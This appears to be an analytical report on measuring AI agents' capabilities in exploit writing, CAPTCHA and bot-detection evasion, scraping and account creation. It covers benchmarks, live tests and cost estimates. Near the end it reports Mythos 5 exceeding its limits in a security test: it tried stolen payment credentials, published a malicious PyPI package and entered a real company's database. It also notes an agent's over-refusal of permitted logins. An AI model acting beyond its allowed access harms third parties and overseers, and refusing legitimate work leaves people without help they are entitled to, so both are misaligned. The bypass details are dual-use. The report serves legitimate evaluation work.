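Opus 4.8 scored on 38.5% of OSS-Fuzz targets according to Anthropic's system cards for Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, but failed on 38.5% according to the Sonnet 5 card. The table follows the Opus cards. If the Opus cards are right, Sonnet 5 found flaws in more targets than Opus 4.8 did, although Anthropic ranked Sonnet 5 slightly lower.

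Anthropic concluded that Opus 5 was almost as good as Mythos 5 at finding flaws but not at exploiting them. The OSS-Fuzz results fit this conclusion, because the two models found flaws about equally often but Mythos 5 produced 13 complete exploits and Opus 5 produced 4. The sample is small, however. If each exploit had been equally likely to come from either model, a split at least this uneven would still occur about 5% of the time. The larger numbers from ExploitBench and Firefox make the gap in exploitation much more convincing.

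The Firefox test is weaker evidence about finding vulnerabilities than Anthropic suggests. Anthropic treats the test's partial scores as a sign that Opus 5 is nearly as good as Mythos 5 at finding them. But the model starts with crashes that an earlier Claude model had already found, and a partial score means it got partway to an exploit. So the two models are close at the start of exploitation as well, and differ more at later stages.

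The ten-step calculation would predict that pattern. If a Firefox exploit took ten equally difficult steps, the models' success rates would imply a reliability per step of about 78% for Opus 4.8, 94% for Opus 5 and 99% for Mythos 5. Nobody knows how many steps the exploits took, but a modest difference in reliability could explain much of the gap without Opus 5 lacking any particular piece of knowledge.

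The UK AI Security Institute's results complicate the picture further. Its testers gave an early version of Opus 5 three simulated networks to attack and judged it about as capable as Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview:

- On an office network with weak security, it completed the whole attack in 8 of 10 attempts.
- On a similar network with basic defences, it reached step 22 of 23, one step further than any earlier model, though it completed fewer steps on average than the two Mythos models.
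- On an industrial control system, it failed to finish but completed more steps on average than Mythos 5. Only Mythos Preview had ever finished, in 3 of 10 attempts.

Nobody was defending these networks, and the testers gave the model its starting point. Even so, these were complete attacks, which require exploiting weaknesses as well as finding them. Opus 5 also came close to Mythos 5 on ExploitGym, another test of exploit-writing, with a two-hour time limit. Opus 5's shortfall is therefore clearest in writing difficult exploits for browsers and similar software, and doesn't extend to every kind of attack.

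The hardest question is whether the missing training caused the shortfall. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 5*, attributes part of it to Anthropic's decision to avoid training on cyber tasks. Weaker general ability doesn't obviously explain the rest, because Anthropic found Opus 5 comparable to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on many ordinary tests, and ahead on some. But Fable 5 costs twice as much as Opus 5, which suggests it is a larger model, and size may matter more in long exploits than in most office work.

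The comparison would be cleaner if Mythos 5 were known to have had special cyber training, but Anthropic didn't state in its comparison of the two models whether it did. Carlini and colleagues wrote that Anthropic had not explicitly trained the cyber skills of its predecessor, Mythos Preview, and that they had emerged from general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy. Yet Mythos Preview was also better than Opus 5 at finishing exploits. According to Anthropic, it completed 12 on OSS-Fuzz, compared with 4 for Opus 5, and succeeded in 70.8% of Firefox attempts, compared with 52.4%.

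If Anthropic left special cyber training out of both models, its absence can't explain the difference between them. But the two statements may mean different things. A company that doesn't explicitly train a skill may still include some security exercises among thousands of programming tasks, while one that avoids cyber tasks presumably removes those exercises. Anthropic could settle this by publishing how many such tasks each model practised on.

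The comparison among the models without deliberate cyber training is more informative. Sonnet 5 completed 0 Firefox exploits, Opus 4.8 completed 22 and Opus 5 completed 131. If Anthropic's description is accurate, its models went from almost no skill to frequent success through general improvements, without any special exercises. Opus 5 still gained the skill, though the lack of such exercises may have kept it behind Mythos 5.

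### What avoiding cyber training leaves in

A model trained without cyber exercises still learns from a lot of relevant material. The public web pages in Opus 5's training data include many reports of software flaws and the code that fixed them, and the synthetic data could pass on some of what other models knew.

Ordinary programming practice may matter even more. A programmer who debugs a crash works out which input caused it and which line of code handled that input badly. Someone looking for a security flaw does much the same before a crash has happened. A developer could remove every exercise labelled "security" and still teach the model this skill whenever it repaired a program.

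Writing an exploit is further from normal programming work than finding a flaw. A programmer who finds a faulty line usually fixes it, and rarely has to use it to take control of someone else's computer. This would explain why Opus 5 caught up with Mythos 5 in finding flaws sooner than in exploiting them. It also fits Epoch AI's view that models were already good at finding flaws before Mythos Preview, whose clear advance was in exploitation. The number of serious flaws reported by 21 organisations did rise after Mythos Preview's release, to 262% above the 2025 level in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in credits for using the model, so part of the rise may come from more searching rather than greater skill.

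Training a model to refuse harmful requests may also expose it to descriptions of attacks. The statement "We did not train for this" usually covers only what the model practised, so a useful account of an untargeted skill would also cover what the model read and what it learned to refuse.

### Do browsing skills follow the same pattern?

The cyber results are only indirect evidence about false accounts and refund fraud, but they suggest that skills from general training should transfer best to abusive tasks that resemble ordinary work. Collecting public data means writing a simple program, running it and correcting its errors, all of which general coding practice teaches. Filling in a sign-up form is even closer to ordinary work. A developer who trains an agent to do these tasks for honest customers should assume that it can also do them for dishonest ones.

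Results on the UK institute's simulated networks support this expectation. The networks' weaknesses included outdated software, configuration errors and reused passwords, which system administrators routinely deal with. Opus 5 did as well as the Mythos models on these networks but lagged behind them at writing browser exploits, which few administrators ever do. How closely a skill resembles ordinary work may therefore predict transfer better than how much harm it could cause, although three simulations are a small basis for a general rule.

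Solving a difficult CAPTCHA is in some ways more like writing an exploit, because few office tasks require it. General improvements in vision and clicking should help, but agents may still do worse than they would with specific practice on CAPTCHAs. It is harder to predict whether agents will pass non-interactive checks, because passing often depends more on resources than on training.

Learning also depends on feedback. A crash is a clear sign that the model has found a bug in a program. But a website that flags a visitor as a possible bot may let it finish the sign-up form and delete the account a week later, so training that checks only for a confirmation page would reward a failed attempt. Success at fraud depends on whether a person believes the story, which is harder for a developer to check than whether an agent created a calendar entry. General agent training probably includes little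 direct practice at fraud, though models do get plenty of practice at writing persuasively.

Developers can test these expectations more easily than in the cyber case, because they often build the practice websites used in reinforcement learning and know which ones contain CAPTCHAs or registration forms. They could start two copies from the same partly trained model, leave those sites out of one copy's training, and compare the two step by step. An outsider who can't do this can ask the developer whether the practice sites included CAPTCHAs, whether the agent earned a reward for getting past them, and whether anyone removed examples from the pretraining data.

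## Measuring how agents get past bot detection

Experiments in 2026 broadly confirmed that practice helps agents solve CAPTCHAs and that getting past non-interactive checks depends more on resources than on training. However, the measured benefit of practice varied widely between tests.

### The two families of check

In *Explaining CAPTCHA*, Rijo (2026) describes the premise of CAPTCHAs as economic. The puzzle should take little effort for a person and much more for software, which makes it costly to register accounts or copy pages at machine speed. The first CAPTCHAs showed distorted text. Once software could read it, designers switched to grids of photographs, sliders, and puzzles that require counting or comparing objects. Google's reCAPTCHA v2 and its competitor hCaptcha are familiar examples.

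Non-interactive checks include Google's reCAPTCHA v3 and Turnstile, from the internet company Cloudflare. reCAPTCHA v3 gives each session a score from 0 to 1, where a low score means a likely bot, and the website chooses the cut-off (0.5 by default). Turnstile tests the browser in the background and at most shows a box to tick. The "invisible" version of reCAPTCHA v2 is a hybrid that checks in the background and shows a grid of pictures only when the result is inconclusive.

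*Broken Gates* (Ousat, Turkmen and colleagues, 2026) reports that websites have moved towards non-interactive checks mainly because puzzles drive customers away. A whole session also provides more evidence about a visitor than one puzzle. Puzzles no longer cost abusers much either, because commercial solving services charge $0.10 to $5 per thousand answers.

Ousat and colleagues searched the landing pages of 350,174 popular websites for four well-known bot-detection services and found at least one on 35,786 of them. About two-thirds of those sites used reCAPTCHA v3 and a quarter used v2. The true numbers are higher, because sites usually put such checks on login and sign-up pages.

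Many sites do little to block bots. DataDome, which sells bot protection, sent ten test bots to 21,491 sites, and 65.3% let all ten through (Rijo, 2026, *Full bot protection drops to 2.4% of popular websites, DataDome finds*). DataDome benefits from alarming figures, but if this one is roughly right, suppressing an agent's CAPTCHA skill would make no difference on most websites.

### How much special training adds

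*CAPTCHA Solving for Native GUI Agents* (Chen, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest measurement of targeted training. The team, at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, wrote a program that generates seven types of CAPTCHA and varies their appearance so that a model can't memorise them. They trained copies of Qwen3-VL, an open model that can read screens, on about 160,000 worked examples, and mixed in 73,000 examples of ordinary computer use to protect the model's other skills. They named the trained models ReCAP.

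Each model then tried the same 1,000 new puzzles from the generator, with five steps for most puzzles and eight for the two longest types. The table shows the share solved by the 32-billion-parameter "Instruct" version of Qwen3-VL, before and after special training, and by two general commercial models.

| Puzzle type | Qwen3-VL-32B | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3 Flash | Qwen3-VL-32B after special training |
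|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distorted text | 35.8% | 58.9% | 62.9% | 80.1% |
| Distorted text, compact page | 32.4% | 55.6% | 71.8% | 66.2% |
| Drag an icon onto its match | 64.1% | 92.3% | 89.4% | 97.9% |
| Click the named icon | 71.3% | 94.9% | 81.6% | 95.6% |
| Find the target among several pages | 50.7% | 30.8% | 31.5% | 73.3% |
| Slider | 14.0% | 37.8% | 79.7% | 100% |
| Grid of photographs | 7.9% | 29.3% | 10.7% | 77.1% |
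| All | 39.3% | 56.8% | 59.9% | 84.2% |

The commercial models nearly matched the specially trained one on icons, which resemble the buttons every computer-use agent learns to click. They were much worse on photograph grids, and on the paged puzzles they did worse than even the untrained Qwen model.

By a rough estimate from these scores, better general training gives an agent somewhat less than half the improvement that special training does. Special training raised the Qwen model's score from 39.3 to 84.2, a gain of 44.9 points. GPT-5.4 scored 56.8, which is 17.5 points above Qwen's original score, or about 39% of that gain. Gemini 3 Flash scored 20.6 points above Qwen's original score, or about 46% of the gain.

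The estimate has the usual weaknesses of comparing different models. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash probably differ from Qwen3-VL in size, and their undisclosed training data may include CAPTCHA practice.

The answer also depends on which Qwen model is the starting point. Chen and colleagues trained four, two of them smaller and two of them "Thinking" versions that reason at length before acting. Repeating the calculation for each gives quite different shares:

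| Starting model | Before | After | Share of gain covered by GPT-5.4 | Share covered by Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32B Instruct | 39.3% | 84.2% | 39% | 46% |
| 32B Thinking | 29.7% | 81.0% | 53% | 59% |
| 8B Instruct | 24.7% | 78.6% | 60% | 65% |
| 8B Thinking | 28.7% | 71.9% | 65% | 72% |

Changing the puzzles matters even more. The ReCAP models were trained on puzzles from the same generator as the test. Chen and colleagues also tested them on 26 kinds of CAPTCHA from real providers that were absent from the training data. On these, training raised the 32B Instruct model's average score only from 31.3% to 42.7%. GPT-5.4 scored 41.2% and Gemini 3 Flash 46.3%, so their leads over the 31.3% starting score were 87% and 132% of the gain from training. On unfamiliar puzzles, a strong general model did about as well as a weaker one with special training.

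Special training hardly affected the larger models' other skills. On six measures of general computer use, the 32B Thinking model's scores changed by less than two points each. The 32B Instruct model's scores changed by less than three points on five of them and rose seven on the sixth. Some smaller models got worse. The 8B Thinking model fell from 92.1% to 80.0% at finding a described item on the screen, and the 8B Instruct model fell from 29.7% to 22.1% on a harder test of the same kind. Chen and colleagues think that smaller models have less capacity for both sets of skills. However, they adjusted the instructions for the trained 32B models on the first of these screen tests, which may have raised those models' scores.

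### What the practice teaches

A higher CAPTCHA score does not always mean better puzzle-solving. In *CaptchaArena*, Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026) tested models on 4,000 puzzles of 20 types. GPT-5.4 solved 49.4%, Claude Sonnet 4 solved 55.6% and Gemini 3.5 Flash solved 69.2%, while two people averaged 94.1%. The score of Qwen3.5-9B, a much smaller model, rose from 11.4% to 71.7% after special training.

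The untrained model had mostly failed because it never pressed the submit button, so the increase in its score overstates how much its skill improved. It averaged 56.6% on the four of the 20 types that submit automatically, and never scored above 0.5% on the other 16. After the first stage of training, the model submitted 96.8% of the time.

The four self-submitting puzzle types therefore give a fairer measure of what the agent learned about puzzles. Its score on these rose from 56.6% to 81.9%, a gain of about 25 points, compared with 60 on the whole test. Four types are a small sample, and they are among the simplest. But finishing a form and pressing submit is an ordinary skill that any developer would teach, and counting it as CAPTCHA skill would lead a developer to overestimate how much there was to suppress.

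Every model still fails most of the time on some puzzles that people usually solve. In one, the visitor must select all the patches of an image that contain a given object. People solved 73.5% of these, and no model solved more than 12.5%. In another, which involves adding up dice, people solved 83.0% and the best model solved 22.5%.

Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CaptchaAgent*, likewise found that exact counting, fine positioning and steps in a fixed order remain difficult. They put additional software around three commercial models instead of training one, and the models solved 21.3 to 25.8 percentage points more puzzles than they did with a commercial browser agent. This software is unrelated to the model of the same name that Zhang and colleagues trained.

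### Right answers that fail

Many CAPTCHAs also record how the visitor moves the pointer and how long each action takes. The HLL benchmark, published in 2026, includes both kinds of evidence. On its slider puzzles, an agent can put the slider in exactly the right place and still fail because it did not move like a person.

Song, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers, Closed Gates*, ran nine general models on nine types of HLL puzzle. Each model worked through four different agent programs, which run its loop of screenshots and actions. The choice of program made a very large difference:

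| Model | Lowest score with any program | Highest score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 6.7% | 46.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 26.7% | 80.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.3% | 38.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 23.3% | 75.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 15.6% | 76.7% |
| Qwen3.7-plus | 21.1% | 65.6% |

The researchers built one of the four programs themselves, and eight of the nine models scored highest with it. They had a reason to tune it more carefully than the others, so the gap may partly reflect extra tuning. Even so, a model's low score in one program is poor evidence of what it can do in another. This is a problem of elicitation, the effort to draw out the most a model can do in a test.

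The researchers also looked at how GPT-5.5 failed with the best of the other three programs. It passed 60 of 90 puzzles, and on another 13 it found the right answer but the check still rejected it. Grading only the answers would have raised its score from 67% to 81%.

### Live tests of eight agents

Researchers cannot save a non-interactive check and replay it later, because the check happens only while a real service scores a real session. Ousat and colleagues therefore put seven of their own login pages online, using four bot-detection services in various settings, and ran them for more than eight months before the final tests.

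The first tests covered seven commercial solving services. All seven passed every test of reCAPTCHA v2, and six also passed every test of Turnstile. Their success rates against reCAPTCHA v3 ranged from zero to 63% and averaged 23%. An outside service can solve a puzzle for a customer because the answer is the same whoever finds it, but it can help much less with reCAPTCHA v3, which scores the customer's own session.

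The researchers then tested agents, with 20 attempts in each setting. An attempt counted as a success only if the agent both passed the check and submitted the login form. Success at puzzles was associated with having a built-in solving service. Two cloud agents whose makers document such a service could pass reCAPTCHA v2 and hCaptcha. Others found and attempted the puzzle but could not finish it, and the commercial agent Manus failed every attempt at every check. A pass by an agent with its own solving service is weak evidence of its language model's skill.

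Comet, the Perplexity browser in the dispute with Amazon, declined to fill in or submit the login forms, citing concerns about bypassing authentication. Its score of zero is therefore evidence about its propensity, and its capability remains unknown. The refusal was arguably an over-refusal, since the researchers owned the sites and were entitled to log in.

To find out what determines the result of non-interactive checks, Ousat and colleagues changed only the identity that four agents' browsers and accounts presented. reCAPTCHA v3 initially gave all four agents scores of 0.1 and rejected them. With an established browser and account identity, and no retraining, the same agents passed 18 to 20 of 20 attempts, with scores between 0.7 and 1.0. The few failures came from agents that did not finish logging in.

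Turnstile instead responded to whether the browser was genuine and how the agent produced its clicks and keystrokes. It admitted one agent in every setting, two in most settings and one in none. The results for invisible reCAPTCHA v2 are less clear because the paper contradicts itself. According to one passage, the check admitted every agent with an established identity, but in the results table it still rejected two of the four.

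The researchers also kept the established identity and swapped the language model. They tried four models in two agent programs, 100 times each. The share of logins completed ranged from 55% to 99%, but every completed login scored at least 0.9 on reCAPTCHA v3. One of the four models was GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. A better model could help the agent log in more reliably, but it could not improve reCAPTCHA's verdict, which was already favourable.

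These results have limits. An agent that fails 20 times out of 20 could still have a true success rate of up to about 14%. The experiments on identity used one browser on desktop computers and apparently a single established account. Google can also change its secret scoring method at any time.

Ousat and colleagues conclude that an established identity, once obtained, adds no measurable cost to each further attempt. They base this on hundreds of logins to their own sites. It may not hold for someone who makes hundreds of thousands, because a service can stop trusting an account that logs in that often.

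The researchers also argue, independently of those numbers, that a non-interactive check must rely on things ordinary people already have, because it has to accept them without bothering them. An abuser can usually get those things too. The researchers suggest tying trust to a particular device so that an abuser can't transfer it to another, which would raise the price of an identity without making anyone solve a puzzle.

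### Tests by companies that sell detection

Companies that sell bot detection also publish tests, which usually measure how many agents a product catches. Roundtable's *Benchmarking Bot Detection Systems Against Modern AI Agents* compares reCAPTCHA v3, hCaptcha, Turnstile, FingerprintJS Pro and Roundtable's own product, Proof of Human, and finds significant differences between them. Because Roundtable designed a test that included its own product, the ranking needs confirmation from a group that doesn't sell bot detection.

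Resemble AI, another seller, reported in autumn 2026 that six bot-detection tools caught between 3.1% and 14.8% of disguised AI agents, while its own product, RAD-S1, caught at least 98.8%. Rijo (2026) points out in *Bot tools caught 3.1% to 14.8% of disguised AI agents* that the company gave neither the sample size nor the rate at which its product mistakes people for agents.

The second omission is more serious, because a product could catch every agent by blocking everyone. Suppose a website has 100,000 visitors, of whom 1,000 are agents. A product that catches 98.8% of the agents flags 988 of them. If it also wrongly flags 2% of the 99,000 people, it flags 1,980 people, and two-thirds of the visitors it flags are human. A website owner could not use such a product to block visitors automatically.

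hCaptcha (2026), which has a commercial interest in CAPTCHAs, argues that they remain effective because they raise an attacker's costs and slow attacks down, even though AI has become better at solving them. The results in *Broken Gates* give this some support. Only two of the seven solving services offered to solve hCaptcha. On its harder puzzles, one of the two succeeded 58% of the time and took well over a minute and a half, though the other succeeded every time.

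### Why the results disagree

Published success rates for reCAPTCHA v2 alone range from almost nothing to 100%. In Roundtable's *Benchmarking Leading AI Agents Against CAPTCHAs*, a test of 2025 models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed 60% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Pro 56%. On the version used by Chen and colleagues, GPT-5.4 passed 77% of the time, Gemini 3 Flash 9%, and the CAPTCHA-solving services 100%.

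Time limits explain some of the failures. GPT-5 did much worse than competing models in Roundtable's test because it reasoned for so long that the puzzles expired. A restricted Claude model also ran out of time in an incident that Schneier (2026) discusses in *Are AIs Still Struggling with CAPTCHAs?*. Both models would score better on a test that paused the clock while they reasoned, but real websites don't do this.

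Reasoning can also lead a model to reject a correct answer. *An AI CAPTCHA solver talked itself out of the right answer* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes an experiment in which a simple script gave several models the correct answer. One model overruled the script and lost 20 points, while weaker models followed it. CAPTCHA scores therefore don't always rise with general ability, and a lower score after a developer changes a model doesn't prove that the model lost the skill.

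The same solver can get different results on the same set of puzzles. Halligan is a research system built for the 26 puzzle types from real providers that Chen and colleagues used. Its creators reported a 60.7% solve rate on them, according to Salman and Bicakci's *CAPTCHAs in the Agentic Era* (2026). When Chen and colleagues ran the released software, it averaged 38.7%. Differences in the underlying model, the step limit or the display could each account for part of the gap. A 20-point difference between two papers is therefore weak evidence that one agent is better than another.

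The models in these tests are also ageing. The strongest that Song and colleagues tested, in a paper from October 2026, include GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 are newer and may well solve more puzzles than any of the figures here suggest.

### What the model, the training and the surroundings each supply

Comparisons that change one thing at a time are more useful for attribution than rankings of agents. Four of them are available:

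| What changed | What stayed the same | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model, from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 | Agent program and HLL puzzles | 46.7% | 80.0% |
| Special training on CAPTCHAs | Starting model and generated puzzles | 39.3% | 84.2% |
| The agent program | GPT-5.5 and HLL puzzles | 26.7% | 80.0% |
| Browser and account identity | Agent and reCAPTCHA v3 | 0% | 90–100% |

The rows come from different tests, so their gains can't be ranked by size. The improvement in the first row may not come from general training, because OpenAI may have trained GPT-5.5 on CAPTCHAs.

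Before special training, the model can already read, point, and try again after a mistake. These ordinary skills are enough for many of the easier puzzles, and a developer can't remove them without damaging the agent. Special training improves accuracy on difficult puzzles, especially ones that resemble the practice examples. A developer can most easily leave out this training in the next model, and the small changes in the 32B models' general scores suggest that omitting it would have little effect on general ability.

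Leaving CAPTCHA solving out of an agent's training would not stop a determined abuser, who can buy answers from a solving service. Building a specialised solver doesn't take much human help either. Salman and Bicakci trained a small image classifier on a general model's answers, with no human labelling. Together, the two models identified 85.4% of images correctly across 16 kinds of object. The classifier often learned a new kind of object after seeing it in one or two puzzles, although the general model was right only about 70% of the time.

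An agent's surroundings supply the identity of its browser and account, and sometimes a CAPTCHA-solving service. Changing the model's weights can't remove these. The four agents that passed reCAPTCHA v3 would have passed even if their models couldn't solve CAPTCHAs, because the check never showed them one. Training a model to refuse could still help, because an agent that declines to log in, as Comet did, doesn't use the identity it has.

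To check whether suppression worked, a developer should therefore test the agent in the same environment before and after, with any solving service switched off. The test should record separately whether the agent found the right answer, whether it submitted that answer and whether the website accepted it. If only the acceptance rate falls, the likely cause is the website or the account, and the model has probably kept its skill.

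## Measuring scraping and account creation

Scraping and account creation consist mostly of ordinary office work, so nearly every useful agent can do both to some degree. A test therefore has to measure how much data an agent can collect or how many accounts it can open, what that costs, and where the agent gets stuck.

### Choices that change the score

Testers can use live websites or mock ones, which they build themselves or copy from real pages. A mock site stays the same between tests, and its builder knows the right answers, but a saved page can't detect that a visitor has just opened 500 others. Live sites have real defences, but they change from week to week, and opening false accounts on somebody else's site would itself be abuse. Live tests therefore suit small amounts of scraping better than account creation.

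The number of attempts allowed can change a score substantially. An agent with a 50% chance of success on each attempt has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once in five independent attempts. The higher figure is usually the relevant one for account creation, because the website shows which attempt worked. It is misleading for collecting phone numbers, because someone with five different answers can't tell which is right.

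A score for the whole chain of steps shows whether the abuse would work, but not which step failed. An agent that fills in every field correctly but fails the CAPTCHA opens no accounts, so it scores zero. A developer who sees only that score may conclude that there is nothing to suppress, although the agent could open accounts as soon as somebody supplied the CAPTCHA answers.

### Collecting personal data

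Kim, Song and colleagues (2025), in *When LLMs Go Online*, tested whether models could compile contact details from the live web. They gave each model only the name of a university and asked for its computer science professors, then for each professor's email address, phone number, office and personal web page. They tested three models from 2024 on ten leading universities. The table shows the results for the two models that complied, when they could search the web and follow links.

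| | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| Professors correctly named | 570 | 612 |
| Email address found | 95.9% | 94.6% |
| Office found | 91.2% | 88.6% |
| Personal web page found | 77.7% | 92.0% |
| Phone number found | 71.4% | 62.4% |

The percentages are shares of the professors each agent named, so they leave out any professors it missed. Without web access, Claude produced 795 correct names from memory, along with 589 wrong ones, so its more careful list of 612 left out at least 183 real professors.

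The scoring was also generous, because Kim and colleagues asked for each professor's details five times and counted an item as found if any of the five answers matched what was online. If GPT-4o's answers were independent, a single answer would be right only about 47% of the time for email addresses and 22% for phone numbers. Answers from one model to the same question tend to agree, so the true single-answer rates are probably higher, but the published figures don't measure them.

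The third model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, refused to collect personal data with or without web tools, so its capability is unknown.

Most of the skill came from the web tools. When Kim and colleagues asked GPT-4o to name the students in particular professors' groups, fewer than 1% of the names it gave from memory were right. Once it could follow links, 99% of the names it gave were right, and it found 99% of the students listed. The weights were the same in both cases, so removing what the model remembers about people would do little to stop it from looking them up.

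Persistence also affected the results. Claude found no student list for 10% of the professors because it tended to stop when a link wasn't clearly labelled, whereas GPT-4o followed such links.

### What an 88.7% success rate measured

In *WebCloak*, Li, Qiu and colleagues studied image scraping. They saved 237 pages from 50 popular websites and marked the 10,895 images that a scraper should find. Their main measure was recall, the share of those images that a scraper extracted.

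Li and colleagues first tried 32 scrapers on five of their 237 pages. Nineteen of the scrapers were programs that a chatbot wrote for the user to run. The others were crawlers with a built-in language model, or agents that browsed for themselves. The scrapers extracted anywhere from none of the data to nearly all of it. The researchers then ran the best scraper of each kind on all 237 pages, where average recall was between 60% and 71%. A later passage in the paper gives 54% to 63% for what appears to be the same test.

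The 88.7% in the paper's abstract is the average for those three scrapers, not all 32, on 27 pages the researchers picked because they were especially easy to scrape. Using such pages was a sensible way to test a defence under the worst conditions, but the figure overstates how well the scrapers did on typical pages.

The gap between the scrapers widened when the requests were more selective. When the researchers asked only for images that met a condition, such as those of five-star recipes, the recall of programs written by Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 94% to 24%, while that of Browser-Use, an agent that reads each page as it goes, rose from 78% to 81%. A short program can easily collect every image on a page, but choosing among them requires understanding the page's content, so tests that only request every image will miss this difference.

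The agents that worked only from the screen did badly. Anthropic's computer use with Claude 3.5 and one other agent tried to save images as a person would, and usually got lost after a few steps. Such agents have improved greatly since then, but poor elicitation can still make a model look less capable than it is, because a model that fails at scraping by clicking may succeed by writing a program. Testers should let the agent use every method that its customers can use.

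A website's defences can also lower an agent's score. WebCloak, the defence that Li and colleagues built, scrambles a page's underlying code on each visit while leaving its appearance almost unchanged. It cut recall to zero, and recall stayed below 2% even when the researchers told the scrapers how the defence worked. But WebCloak may not stop agents that work from screenshots, and the screen-only agents in the study were too weak to show whether a more capable one could scrape the protected pages.

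### Reaching the page

Tests on saved pages measure extraction, or picking out the right information once a page is open. *Beyond BeautifulSoup* (Bhardwaj, Diwan and Wang, 2026) also measured access. It used 35 sites, most of them live, sorted into five levels of difficulty. Testers played novices who already had accounts, and made up to three attempts per site. The table shows the share of runs with complete and correct output for two agents and for programs that a language model wrote using BeautifulSoup, a common tool for reading web pages.

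| Type of page | Written program | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Simular.ai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple public page | 93% | 100% | 100% |
| Complex public page | 80% | 57% | 100% |
| Password login | not supported | 20% | 63% |
| Login with an emailed code | not supported | 12% | 70% |
| CAPTCHA demonstration page | not supported | 5% | 10% |

Simular.ai extracted everything from public pages and almost nothing from behind a CAPTCHA. The information behind the CAPTCHA wasn't necessarily harder to read, so the agent mostly failed because it couldn't reach it. A developer who saw only an average over all five rows might think the agent was mediocre at scraping, when it was excellent at extraction but poor at getting past CAPTCHAs.

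The login rows are harder to interpret, since a success rate alone doesn't show whether Claude was unable to log in or declined to. They are also out of date, because agents have since become far better at using computers and should now find an ordinary login much easier.

### Extraction is not scale

None of these studies measured scraping on a harmful scale. Looking up one professor's office is a normal use of a university website. Scraping becomes harmful when someone compiles thousands of people's details into a list for fraudsters, or copies so much of a site that it slows down or loses business.

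Price is no longer much of an obstacle. Kim and colleagues report that a task with GPT-4o costs about 2 cents and takes under 10 seconds. At those rates, asking five times about each of 570 professors would cost $57 and take about eight hours.

Reading pages one at a time is slow for very large collections. Browser-Use took about four minutes per page in the tests by Li and colleagues. At that rate, a million pages would take nearly eight years, or about three days with a thousand copies running at once. Anyone with enough money can run a thousand copies, but keeping a website from blocking them takes network addresses and accounts, which are outside resources. Abusers who want a million pages with the same layout have long been able to use an ordinary scraping program instead.

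Language models change scraping most by reducing the work of adapting to each new site. In a small comparison by Li and colleagues, five experts writing code by hand needed about 31 minutes per website, while five novices with AI tools needed between one and a half and just over four minutes. This helps most when information is scattered across many differently designed sites, as professors' contact details are. Suppressing an agent's scraping skill would therefore do more to protect many small websites than a single large one.

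A tester can measure scale safely by building a mock site that limits visits and counting how many correct records the agent collects per hour and per dollar. The tester should also record whether the agent slows down when it reaches the limit or looks for a way around it.

### Opening accounts in tests of self-replication

Researchers have published much less about account creation. Some of the evidence comes from tests of self-replication, which measure whether a model can copy itself to other computers. A copy needs a computer to run on, and renting one usually requires an account and a means of payment, and sometimes proof of identity.

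The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measures the component skills with a benchmark called RepliBench. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, success rates on its self-replication tests rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025. AISI describes the test environments as controlled and simplified.

That average is a poor measure of the ability to open accounts, because a model could raise it by getting better at copying files. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* reports that the institute thought models were unlikely to replicate themselves in real conditions, partly because they struggled to obtain new computing resources and keep access to them. So the part of self-replication most like opening an account was still a weak point in 2025. A developer deciding what to suppress would need separate success rates for completing a registration,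 paying and passing an identity check.

### Mythos 5 registers an account

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its models had broken into real systems during security tests. One of them gives a fuller picture of account creation. Claude Mythos 5 had to break into a fictional company's computer and retrieve a piece of secret text. It was told in its instructions that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had given it access.

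The model found the connection early. It then set out to publish a software package containing malicious code on PyPI, the public index from which most Python software is installed, so that the fictional company's computer might install it. Publishing there requires an account, which requires an email address.

About 1,300 of the session's 1,881 actions came between this decision and the first publication. Anthropic's timeline shows the model trying many email providers between actions 85 and 300, then searching until about action 560 for a phone number, which some providers required. To pay for a number, it tried to use other people's payment credentials and to find cryptocurrency, but failed. It eventually found a free email service that PyPI accepted.

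InternetUA's *Небезпечна помилка Anthropic* (2026), a Ukrainian news report on the published transcript, says the CAPTCHA took up hundreds of the transcript's 1,022 pages. The model read a set of distorted letters correctly, then spent a long time comparing nearly identical pictures of crocodiles and frogs to find the odd one out. Even after it had learned to solve the puzzles, it reasoned for more than two minutes and the site's approval expired, so it kept failing until it worked faster.

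The registration succeeded, and Mythos 5 published three versions of the package, which 15 outside systems installed. Anthropic believes that all 15 belonged to security companies that deliberately install new packages to inspect them. One company's system leaked its credentials, which the model used to enter that company's live database. PyPI removed the package within an hour. The model was still targeting the fictional company's computer and preparing another package when the session timed out.

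This model's skills were uneven. It usually succeeded at writing Firefox exploits, but it spent much of a session stuck on a sign-up page that most people finish in minutes. The delays also match the breakdown of a sign-up into steps. Filling in the form was a minor problem, but the model couldn't get a phone number, which is an outside resource, and it had only part of the specialised skill needed for the CAPTCHA.

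Mythos 5 made up for the missing skill with persistence. It passed after hundreds of steps, but might well have failed under a limit like the five to eight steps per CAPTCHA that Chen and colleagues allowed in their benchmark. The sessions in these incidents lasted between 10 and 34 hours, which is far too slow for somebody who wants hundreds of accounts. The case shows that the model could open one account on a protected site when it had a strong reason to, but a success rate can't be estimated from a single case.

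### Using a skill that nobody asked for

In benchmarks for scraping and CAPTCHAs, agents are instructed to use the skill being tested. Mythos 5 opened an account without being told to, as a means to another goal, so the case is evidence of propensity as well as capability.

The setting was unusual because the task was to hack something and Anthropic had switched off the classifiers and monitoring that normally guard its released models, although Mythos 5 still had its safety training. The model also kept writing that the internet around it was simulated. Anthropic doubts that this excuses the model's behavior. When other copies of Mythos 5 were shown the same evidence piece by piece, they judged 79% of it to come from real systems.

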